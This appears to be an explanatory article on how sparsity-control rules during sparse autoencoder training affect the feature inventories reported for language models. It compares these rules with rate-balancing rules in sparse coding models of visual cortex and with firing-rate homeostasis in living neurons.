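# How sparsity control during training shapes the features that sparse autoencoders report

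## What sparse autoencoders report and why their training matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It reconstructs that activity using a few of its many thousands of units, which people interpret as concepts in the larger network, such as French text, percent signs, or citations of court cases. The concepts they find depend on both the larger network and how the SAE was trained, especially the rules that keep most of its units inactive on any one input.

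### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector. One could try to read its entries, the neurons, one at a time, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Most work on SAEs therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which a concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

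x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wⱼ is the direction of concept j and fⱼ is how strongly the concept is present in the input. On any one input, most fⱼ are zero.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one concept picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require that a single decoder can still read the concepts back to a stated accuracy. They also warn that polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, do not prove superposition. If two concepts lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts' directions do not overlap.

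The survey's example of three concepts in a plane shows why the crowding can be harmless. The concepts' directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the scores along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative scores to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no concepts present.

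So superposition works when concepts rarely occur together and the decoder has a threshold. Shi and colleagues also store two independent on-off concepts on a single line, in opposite directions. If each concept is present on 5 percent of inputs, a decoder that sets negative scores to zero recovers about 95 percent of each concept's variance. No purely linear decoder recovers more than half, however rare the concepts are.

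### The autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to find the directions wⱼ without knowing them. Its units are called latents, a word that leaves open whether they match anything in the model. Let x be an activation vector and let the SAE have n latents, usually many more than x has entries. Apart from notation, the following equations are those in Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*:

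sᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

zᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ is above the threshold θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

The first line is the encoder. The vector eᵢ is the direction that latent i detects, b is an offset common to all latents, cᵢ is the latent's own offset, and sᵢ is its score. The second line determines whether the latent is active, and zᵢ is its activation. The third line is the decoder. Each active latent contributes a direction dᵢ, scaled by zᵢ, and the sum x̂ is the reconstruction. The directions dᵢ together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction.

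Training only to minimize reconstruction error would allow every latent to fire on every input, so training also needs a sparsity rule. The earliest method for language models sets the threshold θᵢ to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores on each input, which amounts to a threshold that varies by input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

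L0 is the average number of latents active per input, and a latent's activation frequency is the fraction of inputs on which it fires. The frequencies of all the latents sum to L0, so fixing L0 sets their average frequency but does not determine how the firing is divided among them. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, the average frequency is 1 in 256. All the latents could fire equally often, or 64 could fire on every input while the rest never fire.

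### From latents to an inventory

A trained SAE is a set of numbers, so to turn it into a feature inventory, researchers run a large text corpus through the model and the SAE and collect the passages on which each latent fires most strongly. A person or a language model reads these top-activating examples and writes a label for the latent. Careful teams then score the label on new passages, using both passages that activate the latent and passages that don't.

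Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using 100 passages of each sort. The labels scored an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often" scored 0.94, and one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87.

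The sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction in a language model tend to have something in common, so a persuasive label is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which people looked for a common pattern in sets of sentences that strongly activated a single neuron or a random direction. They found one in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 percent of the sets of sentences picked at random.

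Inventories of this kind became popular with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which included browsable lists of features from a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Later dictionaries reach millions of latents. Researchers use them to watch for a concept while a model runs, steer the model by strengthening or suppressing a latent, trace which concepts feed into an answer, and compare a model before and after further training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools the company tried for investigating the model's behavior. Some people have hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which would let them check, for instance, that the model will never lie.

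Where a dictionary entry came from matters more for more ambitious uses. Steering a model with a latent requires only that the latent has the intended effect, but concluding that a model lacks a concept because the dictionary lacks it requires that training would have found the concept if the model had it. The dictionary's size does not support that conclusion, because the experimenter chose the size. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers who released Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, said that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

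### Why early winners keep winning

The difficulty starts with the way an SAE learns. To reduce the error on an input, training moves each decoder direction a little along the part of the input that the reconstruction missed:

dᵢ ← dᵢ + η zᵢ (x − x̂)

where η is the step size. The activation zᵢ multiplies the whole correction, so if latent i did not fire, dᵢ stays where it was. The encoder direction eᵢ gets no correction either, because a small change to a score below the threshold leaves the output unchanged. Only active latents learn.

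A small example shows what can follow. It has two latents, A and B, and only the one with the higher score fires on each input. Each latent uses one direction of length 1 for both detecting and writing, with no offsets. The data contain two concepts, p and q, whose directions also have length 1 and overlap with a dot product of 0.6. At the start, A scores 0.30 on p and 0.20 on q, while B scores 0.25 on both, so A fires on p and B fires on q. Training then applies the update above with a deliberately large step size of 1, rescaling the updated direction to length 1 each time.

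| Step | Input | Score of A | Score of B | Latent that fires | A's scores on p and q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 0.30 | 0.25 | A | 0.55 and 0.35 |
| 2 | q | 0.35 | 0.25 | A | 0.66 and 0.62 |
| 3 | p | 0.66 | 0.25 | A | 0.92 and 0.67 |

The failure occurs at the second step. B began with the higher score on q, but moving A toward p also moved it toward everything that overlaps with p, including q, so A's score on q overtook B's. From then on B never fires and is never updated. If p and q keep alternating and the steps become small, A settles midway between them, scoring about 0.89 on each and leaving a fifth of every input's squared length unexplained. B could remove that error entirely if it were updated. If q had come first, B would have taken both concepts and A would have stopped firing.

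With these starting scores, A wins both p and q only if their overlap exceeds about 0.26. If p and q were at right angles, A's score on q would have dropped to 0.17 after the first step, and B would have won q as it should. Real SAEs also let dozens of latents fire at once, which gives a latent that starts behind more chances to be selected. Still, the same pattern appeared earlier in sparse coding, the research on images from which SAEs descend. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (Perrinet, 2015) describes the same update as unstable when nothing balances it, because the filters that learn first are more likely to be selected again.

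*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that up to 90 percent of latents can be dead in SAEs trained on language models without a countermeasure. It counts a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents also depends on the activations the SAE is trained on. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on different models and found almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but more than 70 percent on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

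Even a latent that stays alive can be poorly trained if its feature is rare. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an isolated feature, the average correction to the decoder is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error in direction, a latent for a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens gets on average a hundredth of the correction of one for a feature that occurs once in 100. Common optimizers rescale the corrections, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A training run of ordinary length may therefore be long enough to learn common concepts but leave rare ones only partly learned.

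### Three timescales

*An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Perrinet, 2019) separates three processes that run at different speeds: coding, homeostasis and learning.

During coding, the SAE processes one input with fixed directions and thresholds, computing scores that determine which latents fire. Homeostasis is slow feedback that works over many inputs, adjusting thresholds or gains (factors that multiply a latent's score) according to how often or how strongly each latent has been firing. Learning changes the directions over the whole of training. These processes are less distinct in practice, because the same optimizer often adjusts an SAE's thresholds and directions together. Many SAEs have no explicit homeostasis.

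Suppose that after step 1 in the example, a slow rule had multiplied B's score by 1.5 when choosing the winner, because B had not fired. On q, B would then have scored 0.375 against A's 0.35, so B would have fired and training would have moved it toward q. The rule would have changed which directions the SAE went on to learn without directly adjusting any of them.

In Perrinet's simulations on patches of photographs, homeostasis changed the learned features but barely affected the accuracy of the code. If that carries over to language models, two SAEs can reconstruct a model's activations equally well but identify different concepts in them.

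### What changes when only the rule changes

A sparse autoencoder's inventory of features depends on at least five things: the model and layer under study, the text the researchers ran through the model, the number of latents, the random starting point, and the sparsity rule. The sparsity rule includes everything that governs which latents fire and how often, from penalties and thresholds to the revival of dead latents. If two runs differ only in the sparsity rule, any difference between their inventories reflects the training at least in part, because the model is the same. The comparison needs a baseline, because a new random starting point alone changes many entries, as Paulo and Belrose found.

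Entries can go wrong in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A sparse autoencoder can have no latent for a concept that the model represents, perhaps because the latent that might have learned it died early in training or because the concept was too rare. A missing concept increases the reconstruction error, but only slightly, since a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens adds almost nothing to an average over all tokens.

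An SAE can also merge concepts, as it did with p and q in latent A. Researchers call it hedging when an SAE merges parts of correlated concepts because it has too few latents or is allowed to use too few at once. Whether a merged entry is a mistake depends on the model. Networks sometimes store concepts that usually occur together along overlapping directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE that copies this arrangement can describe the model correctly but fail to match a list of the concepts in the data.

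The inventory can also divide the same content differently. One SAE may have a single latent for apostrophes where a larger one has several, each for a different context. A subtler case is absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent already represents its content there. Shi and colleagues describe an example that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short", because a latent for that particular word carries the information about its first letter. Absorption need not increase reconstruction error, and the general latent's top-activating examples look correct, since they all begin with S. Someone who used that latent to find words beginning with S would miss "short" and see no sign of the omission in the inventory.

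## Rate-balancing rules in models of visual cortex

Neuroscientists encountered the problem of early winners in the 1990s, when they began training sparse codes on photographs. Their models had hundreds of units rather than many thousands, and each unit's direction was a small picture, so they could see how a change in the training rules affected it. Over the following decades, they tried several rules to keep a few units from representing all the inputs. Some adjust a threshold and others adjust a gain, and they differ in which quantity they are meant to equalize across units.

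### Sparse coding of photographs

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons, the simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, orientation and scale. The pattern of light and dark that best drives such a neuron is its receptive field. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that a model can develop similar patterns by learning to describe patches of photographs with few active units.

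Their algorithm, SparseNet, treats a patch x, a list of pixel values, as a weighted sum of learned pictures d₁, d₂ and so on. Vision researchers call these pictures filters, and they correspond to an SAE's decoder directions. The algorithm looks for coefficients zᵢ that make this cost small:

C = ‖x − x̂‖² / (2σₙ²) + β Σ log(1 + zᵢ²/σ²)

The first term is the reconstruction error, scaled by the noise level σₙ². The second is the sparsity penalty, where β sets its strength and σ its scale. SparseNet has no encoder, so for each patch it holds the filters fixed and adjusts the coefficients step by step until the cost stops falling. It then moves each filter slightly, using the same update that SAEs use. Olshausen and Field later considered dictionaries with more filters than pixels in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

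Without modification, this procedure goes wrong in two ways. First, training would make the filters grow forever, because the penalty applies to the coefficients but not to the filters. Doubling every filter and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty. Dodds and DeWeese (2019) explain in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* that the remedy is to constrain the filters' lengths, for example by resetting them to 1 after each update.

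Resetting the lengths does not prevent early winners. *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations* (Perrinet, 2010) describes these as the filters that first pick up whatever stands out most in a photograph, such as sharp edges and corners. Perrinet found in 2019 that some units got ahead early under every coding algorithm he tried, including two that minimize a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, so changing how the coefficients are found is not enough to prevent early winners either.

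### Adaptive thresholds and variance gains

The oldest of the balancing rules predates SparseNet. Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, gave each unit its own threshold and adjusted it according to the unit's output:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η(yᵢ − p)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't, p is the target activation frequency and η is a small step size. The threshold rises by η(1 − p) when the unit fires and falls by ηp when it doesn't. If the unit fires on a fraction f of inputs, the threshold changes by an average of η(f − p) per input, so it keeps drifting until f equals p.

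A target frequency alone would allow every unit to fire on the same inputs. Földiák's network therefore also strengthens the inhibition between two units if they fire together more often than p², the rate expected if they fired independently. The paper's title calls this learning "anti-Hebbian" because Hebbian learning would instead strengthen the excitation between units that are active together. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a line of sparse coding networks from Földiák's through models with graded outputs to models with spiking units.

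SparseNet balances the size of the coefficients instead of how often they are nonzero. It keeps a running average Vᵢ of each squared coefficient and changes the filter's length gᵢ accordingly:

Vᵢ ← (1 − ηₕ)Vᵢ + ηₕ × (average of zᵢ² over the latest batch)

gᵢ ← gᵢ (Vᵢ / V₀)^α

V₀ is the target and α controls the speed of the correction. If a unit's coefficients are too large, its filter grows longer, and a smaller coefficient then makes the same contribution. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) ran the original SparseNet code with filters initialized to strong (variance 1) and weak (variance 0.01) random noise. The average filter length fell in the first run, rose in the second, and settled near 0.5 in both.

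Units whose coefficients have equal variance can be active at different rates. A unit with a coefficient of 1 on 10 percent of patches has the same average squared coefficient as one with a coefficient of 10 on 0.1 percent, so SparseNet's rule would not adjust either unit.

It is also unclear whether shortening a filter helps a neglected unit. According to Perrinet, a shorter filter needs a larger coefficient, which makes the unit more likely to win. Zylberberg and DeWeese describe an opposing effect, in which the penalty discourages large coefficients, so short filters make the whole network sparser.

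Both effects appear in a calculation for a single filter of length g, using a penalty λ on the coefficient's size, as in the earliest SAEs for language models. If the patch matches the filter's direction with strength c, the best coefficient is c/g − λ/g², and the unit fires only if c exceeds λ/g. With λ = 0.5 and c = 3, halving g from 1 to 0.5 raises the coefficient from 2.5 to 4. But it also raises the threshold for c from 0.5 to 1, so the unit fires on fewer patches. SparseNet's logarithmic penalty has no sharp cut-off, but a gain that equalizes variance can still move activation frequencies in the wrong direction.

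### SAILnet and the price of a spike

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, returned to adaptive thresholds in a more realistic network, SAILnet (Sparse and Independent Local network). Each unit accumulates input the way a leaky capacitor accumulates charge, emits a spike when the total passes its threshold, and starts again from rest. If unit i emits nᵢ spikes in response to a patch, the threshold changes by

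θᵢ ← θᵢ + η(nᵢ − p)

where p is now a target number of spikes per patch. Zylberberg and colleagues report about 75 spikes per patch across 1,536 units, or roughly 0.05 per unit. At that target, a patch that draws two spikes from a unit raises its threshold by 1.95η, and it takes 39 silent patches to bring the threshold back down.

They also showed where the rule comes from. Suppose training has to minimize the reconstruction error E under two constraints: every unit must average p spikes per patch, and the spike counts of every pair must be uncorrelated, which means that their product averages p². The standard method for such a problem is to add each constraint to the cost with its own multiplier:

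L = E + Σ θᵢ(nᵢ − p) + ½ Σ Wᵢⱼ(nᵢnⱼ − p²)

The second sum runs over pairs of different units. Training adjusts the filters to decrease L and the multipliers to increase it, because raising the penalty for violating a constraint eventually enforces it. The slope of L with respect to θᵢ is nᵢ − p, so a small step up that slope is the threshold update above. The slope with respect to Wᵢⱼ is proportional to nᵢnⱼ − p², which gives Földiák's rule for inhibition.

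It remains to see why a price on spikes should act as a threshold. In the version of L that Dodds and DeWeese give, each unit has its own error term, ½‖x − nᵢdᵢ‖². If one treats nᵢ as a continuous quantity and the filter has length 1, setting the slope of L with respect to nᵢ to zero yields

nᵢ = dᵢ · x − θᵢ − Σ Wᵢⱼnⱼ

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The price comes straight off the unit's score, and so does the inhibition from other units. SAILnet's spiking circuit finds this solution only approximately.

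The derivation connects two seemingly unrelated kinds of sparsity rule. The term θᵢnᵢ penalizes the unit's activity, like the penalty on the sum of activations in the earliest language-model SAEs. In those SAEs, the experimenter sets one penalty coefficient for all latents and doesn't control how often each latent fires. In SAILnet, the experimenter sets a target firing frequency, and each unit's coefficient θᵢ adjusts during training until the unit fires at that frequency.

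With an upper limit on firing rate, the penalty on an underused unit's firing would fall to zero and stay there, but with an exact target it can go below zero, which rewards the unit for firing on inputs where it doesn't reduce the error. Group Bias Adaptation, a training method for SAEs, also steers latents toward target firing frequencies.

The constraints also help justify SAILnet's local filter update. The usual update depends on the error left by all the units together, which is not available at a connection between two neurons. On average, the part of the update that involves other units is proportional to how often pairs fire together. The constraints hold that rate at p², and Zylberberg and colleagues argue that this part can be dropped when firing rates are low and the filters have mixed signs. The remaining rule uses only the activity at the connection itself, but it is valid only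 while the constraints hold.

### Balancing by rank and by frequency

Perrinet's models use a different coder, matching pursuit. It finds the filter that best matches the patch, subtracts that filter's contribution, and repeats on the remainder until it has selected a fixed number of units. This makes the balancing problem easy to isolate, because a rule can change how the coder chooses a filter at each step without changing the chosen filter's coefficient.

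Histogram equalization compares each unit's score with that unit's history. Let Fᵢ(s) be the fraction of past patches on which unit i's coefficient was at most s. The coder selects the unit with the highest Fᵢ(sᵢ) instead of the highest sᵢ, and updates Fᵢ by a small step after each patch. Suppose unit A scores 2.0, which it exceeds on 10 percent of patches, and unit B scores 1.2, which it exceeds on 1 percent. Ordinary matching pursuit would pick A, but equalization picks B because a score of 1.2 is rarer for B than 2.0 is for A.

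For a given set of filters, this choice makes the code less accurate, because the best match reduces the error most. Perrinet expects the filters to learn better if the competition is fair while they are still immature. Once training has converged, the functions Fᵢ are almost identical, and one can drop them without affecting the code. The rule then affects how the finished model processes a patch only through the filters it helped determine.

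Storing a whole distribution for every unit takes a lot of memory, so Perrinet also considered rules that use only a running estimate of each unit's activation frequency pᵢ. If N₀ of the N units are active on each patch and all units are used equally often, each unit's frequency is p₀ = N₀/N.

Equiprobable matching pursuit, which Sandin and Martin-del-Campo proposed in 2017, is the bluntest of them. In Perrinet's notation the gain is

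γᵢ = 1 if pᵢ < p₀(1 + α), and 0 otherwise

so a unit that has been firing too often can't fire at all until its running average drops. Units below the cut-off get no direct help, only less competition.

Perrinet's own rule changes the gain smoothly:

γᵢ = log(pᵢ) / log(p₀)

The formula follows from assuming that a unit's scores are exponentially distributed with mean mᵢ and that the unit fires when its score exceeds a level t. Its firing frequency is then pᵢ = exp(−t/mᵢ), so mᵢ = t / log(1/pᵢ). Firing at frequency p₀ would require a mean of t / log(1/p₀), which is log(pᵢ)/log(p₀) times the actual mean.

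In Perrinet's simulations, 21 of 676 units are active on each patch, so the target frequency p₀ is 0.031. A unit that fires on a tenth of the patches, about three times the target, gets a gain of 0.66. One that fires on a thousandth of them, about a thirtieth of the target, gets a gain of 1.99. These corrections are small relative to the errors.

The correction is also incomplete unless the filters change too. The gain depends on the current frequency, so it returns toward 1 as the unit approaches the target. Under the same exponential assumption, if the filter is held fixed, the unit that would fire at 0.1 without any correction settles where its frequency and gain are consistent with each other, at a frequency of 0.059 and a gain of 0.81. That frequency is still well above 0.031. An adaptive threshold leaves no such gap, because it adds up past errors and keeps moving until the average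 error is zero. Under Perrinet's rule, learning has to close the remaining gap by making the filters respond with more similar strength.

The table applies the rules to a unit that fires on 10 percent of patches when the target is 3.1 percent.

| Rule | Correction | Where the correction stops |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive threshold | The threshold rises by 0.069η per patch on average | Frequency equals the target |
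| Variance gain | None for frequency as such; the filter lengthens if its average squared coefficient is too high | Average squared coefficient equals its target |
| Histogram equalization | The unit wins only with scores that are high by its own standards | All units have the same distribution of coefficients |
| Equiprobable cut-off | The gain drops to 0 | Running frequency falls below the cut-off |
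| Logarithmic gain | The gain drops to 0.66 | Gain reaches 1 at the target, but may settle short of it |

### Similar accuracy, different filters

In 2010 Perrinet trained two dictionaries, each with 324 filters, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from the photographs that Olshausen and Field had used. One run used SparseNet with its variance gain, and the other used matching pursuit with histogram equalization. After 20,000 learning steps, Perrinet measured the error on 100,000 patches for different numbers of active units, and the two methods performed about equally well. The results were also similar when a third coding algorithm processed both dictionaries, so the match did not depend on each dictionary having its own coder.

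Both sets of filters looked like edges, but the filters from equalization were broader, less localized, and more varied than SparseNet's, and they often overlapped.

Because this comparison changed both the coder and the balancing rule, Perrinet ran matching pursuit again with equalization switched off. Some of the resulting filters were less localized, and others were closely spaced, regular stripes that match textures. Neither kind appeared in the equalized dictionary. Perrinet argues that texture filters tend to match any one patch weakly, so without equalization they are rarely selected and change slowly. With equalization, they are selected and updated more often, and they turn into edge filters.

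A reader who treated each dictionary as an inventory of what photographs contain would find edges and textures in the unbalanced one but only edges in the equalized one. Accuracy, usually measured as error for a given number of active units, is little help in choosing between them because the unbalanced dictionary was only slightly worse.

The gap was much larger on a second measure, in which the decoder receives only the order in which the coder selected the units. It reconstructs each coefficient by looking up a typical value for that unit at that rank. Equalization gave the lowest error, SparseNet the next lowest, and the unbalanced dictionary a much higher one. But the lookup works best when the unit selected at a given rank is always at about the same point in its own range, whichever unit it is. The test therefore favors equalization, which trains for this property.

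In 2019, Perrinet compared three conditions with the same coder: no balancing beyond resetting the filters' lengths, SparseNet's variance gain, and histogram equalization. The dictionaries had 676 filters for circular patches 21 pixels across, and Perrinet repeated the training over 10 runs. Training with the variance gain converged much as it did without balancing, while equalization reached a lower final loss. Equalization's advantage is partly built in, because the loss includes a term for how much the units' activity distributions differ from one another, which equalization reduces.

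Perrinet's three conditions produced nearly the same coding accuracy but different filters. The difference was clearest in the most-used and least-used filters. Without effective balancing the dictionary was uneven, and with equalization it was a more homogeneous set of oriented edges. This is consistent with the 2010 finding that equalized filters were more varied than SparseNet's, because they varied more in width even though nearly all of them had become edges.

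The simpler rules gave intermediate results. The equiprobable cut-off performed much like the variance gain, and the logarithmic gain came closer to full equalization. Perrinet also found that the balancing rule mattered more than which of two versions of matching pursuit was used. In a small convolutional network with 20 filters, trained on photographs of faces, the logarithmic gain made the units' frequencies converge. Without balancing, the frequencies stayed unequal, even though both runs began from the same filters.

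It is harder to establish how much the features changed. Perrinet compared the filters by eye in both papers, and a new random start would also have changed some of them. In very long runs in the 2010 paper, individual edge filters slowly drifted from one orientation to another while overall efficiency stayed the same. A difference between two filters is therefore weak evidence. The disappearance of texture filters is better evidence because it involves a whole class of features and Perrinet offers a mechanism for it.

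Dodds and DeWeese found another case where a class of features disappears. They trained SAILnet and a conventional sparse coding algorithm, each with 2,000 units, on photographs and on spectrograms of speech, which show the strength of each sound frequency over time. The two algorithms learned similar features from photographs, but on speech the conventional algorithm found several types that SAILnet lacked, including a checkerboard pattern across time and frequency. New random starts did not substantially change the result.

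Part of the difference arose because SAILnet's units can't take negative values. The rest persisted when Dodds and DeWeese removed that restriction, and further variants pointed to the local learning rules for filters and inhibition as the main cause. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the target frequency, but it shows that two training rules can agree on one kind of data and disagree on another.

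### Comparison with macaque neurons

If accuracy doesn't distinguish between dictionaries, comparing them with recordings from the brain might. Zylberberg and colleagues compared SAILnet's 1,536 filters with 250 receptive fields that Dario Ringach's laboratory had recorded in macaque V1. They fitted each filter and receptive field with a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades with distance from its center, and compared the widths and lengths of the fits. The model's filters covered the whole range of shapes in the macaque data, from small unoriented spots to long edge detectors.

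That comparison used only 299 of the model's filters and 116 of the macaque fields. The researchers had excluded the others because the function fitted them badly or because they lay too close to the edge of the patch. Two years later, Zylberberg and DeWeese avoided the problem by shifting, rotating and resizing the model's filters to match each macaque field as closely as possible. As a benchmark, they matched each macaque field against the other 249 in the same way. The macaque fields matched one another better than the model's filters matched them, by a small but statistically significant margin.

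That study trained two SAILnet networks of 250 units, one starting with high thresholds and strong inhibition and the other with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Activity became less sparse during training in the first and sparser in the second. Both ended with similar sparsity and matched the macaque receptive fields equally well. The final sparsity depended on the model's settings, including the target rate, rather than on the initial thresholds and inhibition.

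Units meet the target rate only on average and only for the kind of images used in training. Every SAILnet unit had the same target, but the trained units' average rates varied widely because each threshold keeps jumping above and below its balance point. Unequal rates in real neurons therefore don't rule out a common target. When Zylberberg and colleagues froze the network and cut the contrast of the patches to a third, the rates shifted downward.

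These tests show that a network with balanced rates can produce filters like those in V1. They don't show how much the balancing contributed, because none of them compares SAILnet with a version that lacks adaptive thresholds. In Perrinet's more direct comparison, balancing produced a more uniform set of oriented filters, which Perrinet judged closer to what physiologists see in mammals.

### Whether equal use is best

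Perrinet also gives a theoretical reason for equal use. In this argument, an active unit sends its address, which takes log₂ N bits, or about 9.4 bits for 676 units. If every address has the same length, a message carries the most information when all addresses are equally likely, so overusing some units wastes capacity.

The conclusion depends on every selection taking the same number of bits. Suppose a dictionary has four filters and the coder uses them in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With addresses of equal length, each selection takes 2 bits. If the more common filters have shorter addresses, as common letters do in Morse code, the average falls to 1.75 bits. Forcing equal use would raise it to 2 again, which would be worthwhile only if the new filters reduced the reconstruction error enough to make up for the extra bits. A brain whose neurons each have a dedicated connection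 may well be closer to the equal-length case, but the photographs alone can't show which case applies.

Requiring units to fire equally often can also conflict with how often causes occur in the data. Suppose one cause is present on 9 percent of inputs and another on 1 percent, never together, and two units each have a target rate of 5 percent. Units that each matched one cause would fire on 9 and 1 percent of inputs. To meet its target, the second unit must also fire for the first cause on 4 percent of all inputs, so it represents a mixture of the two causes.

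The conflict may be mild for photographs. An edge can appear anywhere in a patch, and Dodds and DeWeese note that vertical and horizontal edges are only slightly more common than others, so edge filters at different positions and orientations would have fairly even frequencies anyway. Words and topics have much less even frequencies, so the success of equal targets on photographs is weak evidence for using them on a language model.

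Resemblance to V1 also can't establish that the filters are the true causes of the images, because many learning rules lead to similar filters. Brito and Gerstner, in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (2016), showed that sparse coding belongs to a broader family of learning rules, in which a connection grows with its input multiplied by a nonlinear function of the unit's response. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, belongs to the same family. A match with V1 therefore supports the family more than any one member.

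The preference for oriented edges is also weak. Dodds and DeWeese call them a "shallow optimum" because filters with a bright center and a dark surround, which have no orientation, describe photographs almost as sparsely. Because the difference is so small, a modest change in the training rule can decide which kind of filter a model learns.

Photographs are also not sums of filters. Dodds and DeWeese point out that nearer objects hide what is behind them and that shadows darken what they fall on. A weighted sum can represent neither process explicitly. A dictionary could match every simple cell in V1 and still contain none of the objects, surfaces and lights that produced the photographs. In this field, a "true feature" exists only when researchers generate the images themselves from a known dictionary.

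## How living neurons regulate their firing rates

Földiák's network and SAILnet give every unit the same target rate. Neurons in the visual cortex also regulate their activity, but recordings that follow single cells for days suggest that each tends to return to its own rate. These rates can differ between cells by a factor of a hundred or more. But some cells that lose their usual input are still silent three days later.

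### Synaptic scaling and intrinsic excitability

A neuron fires when current from its synapses pushes its voltage past a threshold. If its firing rate is too high or too low, it can weaken or strengthen those synapses, or change how readily it fires in response to a given input. These corrections return its activity to a level that neuroscientists call the set point.

Synaptic scaling acts on excitatory synapses, whose signals make a neuron more likely to fire. These synapses weaken in a neuron that has been too active and strengthen in one that has been too quiet. According to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, this takes hours to days in rodents, which is slow enough not to disturb the fast fluctuations that carry information. All of a neuron's excitatory synapses change by roughly the same factor a. If their strengths are w and the signals arriving at them are x, the total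 input goes from w · x to a(w · x), so the pattern of signals that drove the cell hardest before still does. Scaling therefore resembles the gains in the sparse coding models.

Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2019), in *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, measured this in young rats. They sutured one eye shut and reopened it on the fifth day. Reopening it roughly doubled firing rates in the part of the visual cortex that the eye serves. One day later, the current from a single packet of transmitter averaged 11.56 picoamperes. Two days after that, in other cells, it averaged 10.51. Applying the function 0.877x + 0.318 to the earlier currents gave a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the later one. The function reduces a current of 10 picoamperes by 9 percent and one of 20 by 11 percent, so the change was close to proportional. The earlier strengthening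 was uneven across synapses, as expected if learning selects particular synapses and homeostasis then scales them all.

A neuron's intrinsic excitability depends mainly on its ion channels. *Homeostatic plasticity in neural development* (Tien and Kerschensteiner, 2018) describes an experiment on cultured neurons from the visual cortex of rat pups. Silencing the neurons increased their sodium currents, which produce spikes, and reduced their potassium currents, which oppose spikes. The stretch of axon where spikes begin can also change its length or position, and in mice it shortens when the eyes first open. These changes are closer to an adaptive threshold than to a gain.

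Either mechanism needs a record of how much the cell has been firing. Calcium is a likely one, because it enters through channels that open when the voltage rises. Moore, Richards and colleagues studied Rem2, a protein whose production responds to this calcium, in *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits* (2018). In mice that had grown up in the dark, 90 minutes of light increased the messenger RNA for Rem2 in the visual cortex but not in the area for touch. Neurons without Rem2 were more excitable and fired spontaneously more often. Deleting the gene only in scattered cells made those cells more excitable, so the effect doesn't depend on a change in the whole network.

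Inhibition depends less on the individual cell's own activity. Tien and Kerschensteiner note that in cultures from the hippocampus, inhibitory synapses adjust when a drug silences the whole culture but not when experimenters silence a single cell.

### Cells that return to their own rates

In 2013 Keith Hengen and colleagues found that firing rates also recover in an intact brain. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of freely moving rat pups for 8 hours a day over nine days, and blocked the vision of one eye partway through. Activity fell, then returned to its earlier level over the next four days. The eye still couldn't see, so the recovery can't be explained by a return of normal input.

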